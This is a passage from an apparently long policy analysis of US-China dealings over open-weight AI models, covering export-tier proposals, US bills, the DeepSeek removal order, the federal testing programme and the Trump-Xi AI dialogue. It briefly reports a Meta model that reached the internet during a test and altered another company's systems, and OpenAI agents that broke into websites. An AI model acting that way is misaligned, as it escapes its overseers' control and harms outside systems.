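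An engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another explanation, which is that most people lack the hardware to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models. The point about the United States is convincing, but the rest is less so, because a criminal group could rent enough accelerators to run K3.

### The Commerce Ministry meetings and the three-tier proposal

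In early July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, also by Webster, quotes the main passages of the report. Reuters cited three people familiar with the discussions, two of whom said that the scope was undecided and that the limits might cover only future models. It wasn't clear when or whether the limits would take effect. Cheung and Wang add that officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

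Webster suggested two signs to watch for: a company that used to publish its best model starts keeping it closed, or an open model comes with limits the government required. The first hadn't happened at Moonshot or Z.ai by late November. Moonshot had since published K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai, which reportedly attended the meetings, had published GLM-5.3. The second is harder to detect, because no one can tell from the weights whether the developer or the government wanted a model's refusals.

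Chinese scholars have made more detailed proposals. At the court's roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source AI into three tiers.

| Kind of technology | What Chen would require |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files it with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | A security assessment and export controls |
| Core technology that affects national security | In principle no open release, or only a limited one under strict control |

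Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models that developers must not publish. It would cover models whose weights could help someone make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems.

Huang's proposed list concerns harm that people could do with a model, so parts of it might match an American safety standard. Chen's proposed top tier could also include a harmless model that China wants to keep for its own advantage. An agreement with the United States on dangerous models would therefore be much easier to build on Huang's test than on Chen's.

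Neither proposal is law. In late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the idea of tiers to a general audience, which suggests some official sympathy, but the account doesn't make rules. Despite its name, China's "Model Law on Artificial Intelligence" is a draft that academics wrote as a reference for future legislation. The rules China has adopted are most developed for AI services hosted inside the country, where the government is particularly concerned with censorship and monitoring. One of these rules, from 2023, commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis, which leaves officials free to favour either.

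If China adopted something like Chen's tiers, trust could rise or fall. American officials might worry less about criminals and terrorists using Chinese models. But American testers would then be unable to download the best Chinese models, and officials might worry more about what the Chinese army was doing with them.

### American support for American open models

The US government also wants open models to succeed, as long as they are American. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to publish their models but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Its reference to their "geostrategic value" suggests that the government wanted them to help the United States compete.

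*Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) explains why this competition seemed more urgent after K3. Chan estimates that Chinese models offer "something like 90%" of an American model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. This figure is loose, since the gap depends heavily on the task. He also says that use of Chinese models is growing even in the United States, and that K3 surprised many people in Washington who had expected China to need many more months to approach Anthropic's Mythos. The release alarmed them because it showed how close the competition was.

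In September 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill by Republican Gabe Evans to promote American open models. According to his office, the bill would require the Commerce Department to publish comparisons of American open models with those of "foreign adversary" countries, covering cost, capability, performance and adoption. Evans presented the bill as part of a race against "Communist China."

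In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused a US bill of a double standard because it would promote American open models while requiring regular public warnings about foreign ones. The newspaper has its own double standard, since it describes China's open models as generous cooperation and doesn't mention the influence China hopes to gain from them. In this exchange, each side treats the other's support for open models as a competitive move.

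After the committee vote, the full House and the Senate still had to pass the bill, and no floor vote had been reported by the start of December. Eleven other AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

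### The debate over banning Chinese models

Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reports that the White House and members of Congress discussed proposals to ban or severely limit models like K3 after its release. Some proposals would have banned models by country of origin or required companies to label them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds.

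The same report claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI had signed the July letter, published by Microsoft, opposing premature restrictions, and Anthropic had denied ever calling for a ban. These statements don't strictly contradict the report, because a company can seek restrictions short of a ban. But both companies compete with cheaper Chinese models, so officials have reason to treat their advice with caution.

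Distillation is a large part of the dispute. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's awareness. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill from April, would act against foreign adversaries who extract key features of closed American models.

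Publishing weights does little to answer this accusation, because testers can't tell from the weights whether a developer trained its model on Claude's output. Chan thinks distillation alone can't explain how close K3 came to the best American models, and credits the talent and resources China has put into AI. If he is right, stopping distillation would slow the Chinese companies less than American opponents of the practice hope.

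Private companies used the models despite Washington's caution. Global Times (2026) reported, citing Zhipu, that Amazon's cloud service made GLM-5.3 generally available in October. Microsoft had offered DeepSeek's R1 earlier. On one American service that directs developers' requests to different models, open-weight models handled 54% of the tokens on 25 August, mostly because of several Chinese models. The share across American business may be much lower, since this figure covers a single day on a service used mainly by developers.

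### Open models and the federal testing programme

The Trump administration runs a voluntary programme to review new AI models for dangerous abilities. It has published little about the programme, but the reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, both Chinese and American. In an article for Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and an association of small technology companies. If he is right, the exclusion isn't a sign that the government trusts open models more than closed ones.

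MacCarthy gives an example of how the exclusion can produce strange results. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The government would apparently review the closed version but not the open one.

Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that people can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a review of the official version shows little about the versions criminals use. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. This reply is weak because the company that runs a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close the account. A better reply is that reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and test the resulting model, as OpenAI did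 with gpt-oss.

MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a review. He argues that a ban could work even though files cross borders in minutes, because most people get large models from Hugging Face or use them through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach. It would work less well against determined criminals than against ordinary businesses, which are the customers least likely to misuse a model. MacCarthy accepts that a ban would not reach foreign hosts and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them. He thinks the United States gives up leverage by letting open models into its market without requiring them to pass a review.

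### The removal of DeepSeek from federal agencies

On 20 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that federal civilian agencies had to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The order had been in effect since the department's secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed it on 24 July. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for the systems they oversee, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

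South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had already blocked DeepSeek's service in February 2025, and the US Navy and several American states had also limited its use. An earlier Senate bill, Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covered the DeepSeek app and services from its parent company, High Flyer. The civilian order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. An American company could therefore lose a sale to an agency because its tool is based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, even if the tool never contacts a server in China.

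Most of the reasons DHS gave apply to DeepSeek's own service but not to a copy of the weights on a government server. The table compares the two on concerns from the order, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* describe it.

| Concern | DeepSeek's app or website | A copy on an isolated government server |
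|---|---|---|
| The company stores users' details and questions in China | Yes | No |
| Chinese authorities could obtain that information | Yes | No |
| The iPhone app has serious security flaws | Yes, for people who use the app | No |
| The model may contain malware or other weaknesses | Yes | Yes, though testing and isolation reduce the danger |
| The model may give inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | Yes | Yes |

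DHS supported its warning about malware in the models with research on the iPhone app, but that research shows nothing about the weights. Its case would have been stronger if it had cited CrowdStrike's findings on the insecure code R1 writes or CAISI's findings on censorship, because those concerns apply to any copy of the models tested.

DHS could defend the wider ban on practical grounds. Checking every product that contains a DeepSeek model would be expensive, and no test can rule out a well-hidden backdoor. An agency that can buy a similar American model has little to gain from accepting even a small risk. This is a reasonable purchasing policy, but under it, publishing the weights did not exempt DeepSeek's models. The secretary has to review the order every year, so new test results could lead to a narrower one. Agencies could also request an exception within 60 days of the order if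 they proposed other ways to reduce the risk.

### From the May summit to the incident channel

Despite these disputes, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that it would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. Asia Times (2026) expected the main subjects to be the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. Discussion of intellectual property would indirectly involve Chinese open models because of the accusations of distillation.

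Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both leaders had accepted Trump's preferred term for the dialogue, "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), while the Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue."

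China's Commerce Ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade talks, in the United States. This added AI safety to existing meetings, but it also placed the subject alongside tariffs and chip controls. A negotiator can therefore delay progress on safety to win a trade concession. The purely technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend would avoid some of this pressure.

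On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described his plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also wanted to keep people in command of AI and to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA pointed out that he didn't say whether the channel was already working.

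### The Shenzhen meeting

On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control," according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the US government hadn't yet published its own account.

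Bessent went further on CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would be the most important result of the meeting, but the Chinese account mentions only human control in general. Neither account explains how one country would check the other's compliance. Published weights wouldn't help much with that, because the same model can advise an officer or act without one.

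At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His position makes a binding international standard for open models unlikely while he is president, though he could still accept an arrangement with China alone.

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US published a rule on renting advanced chips abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December members of both parties in Congress wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported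 that the two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, shortly before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

### What open models contributed to the talks

None of these accounts of the May, September and November meetings mentions open weights as a subject of agreement. Officials may have discussed them privately, particularly in relation to distillation or model testing. But there is no public sign that either government offered its open models as proof of good intentions or accepted the other's as proof.

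The timing also suggests that the dialogue had other causes. The leaders agreed to it in May, two months before K3 came out and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it seems to have started as ordinary diplomacy. K3 may have made the United States more eager to talk. Chinese state media claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, which flatters China. If this is partly true, an open model helped bring about the talks by making Washington fear for its lead.

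The incident channel probably has more to do with AI agents that got out of control. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had broken into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagined a similar attack on sensitive American or Chinese systems. The country whose company ran the agents would need a quick way to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. The known incidents mostly involved closed models on their developers' own machines, so inspecting published weights wouldn't have prevented such a misunderstanding. Neither government gave a reason for the September agreement in its statement, so its link to these incidents is inferred from their timing and subject.

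Open release let American government testers run DeepSeek V4 Pro on their own servers, and let American cloud companies offer Chinese models without sending customers' data to China. The tests gave officials better information about Chinese models. That information may have weakened the case for an immediate ban, but MacCarthy credits the industry's campaign, and nobody has shown that the test results changed the decision.

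Bessent's plan to compare methods for testing models before release is the most promising opportunity to discuss open models in the talks. It resembles the first stage of Loke and Casper's proposal for a technical working group. But for now, American negotiators would be recommending pre-release testing that their own government apparently doesn't apply to open models.

The incident channel could also help with open models, depending on what the two governments count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor interviewed before the Shenzhen meeting, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. It could also include a laboratory in either country discovering that an open model already on thousands of computers can help someone make a biological weapon. An early warning would give the other government time to alert hosts, tighten controls on laboratory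 supplies and look for people trying to use the model this way.
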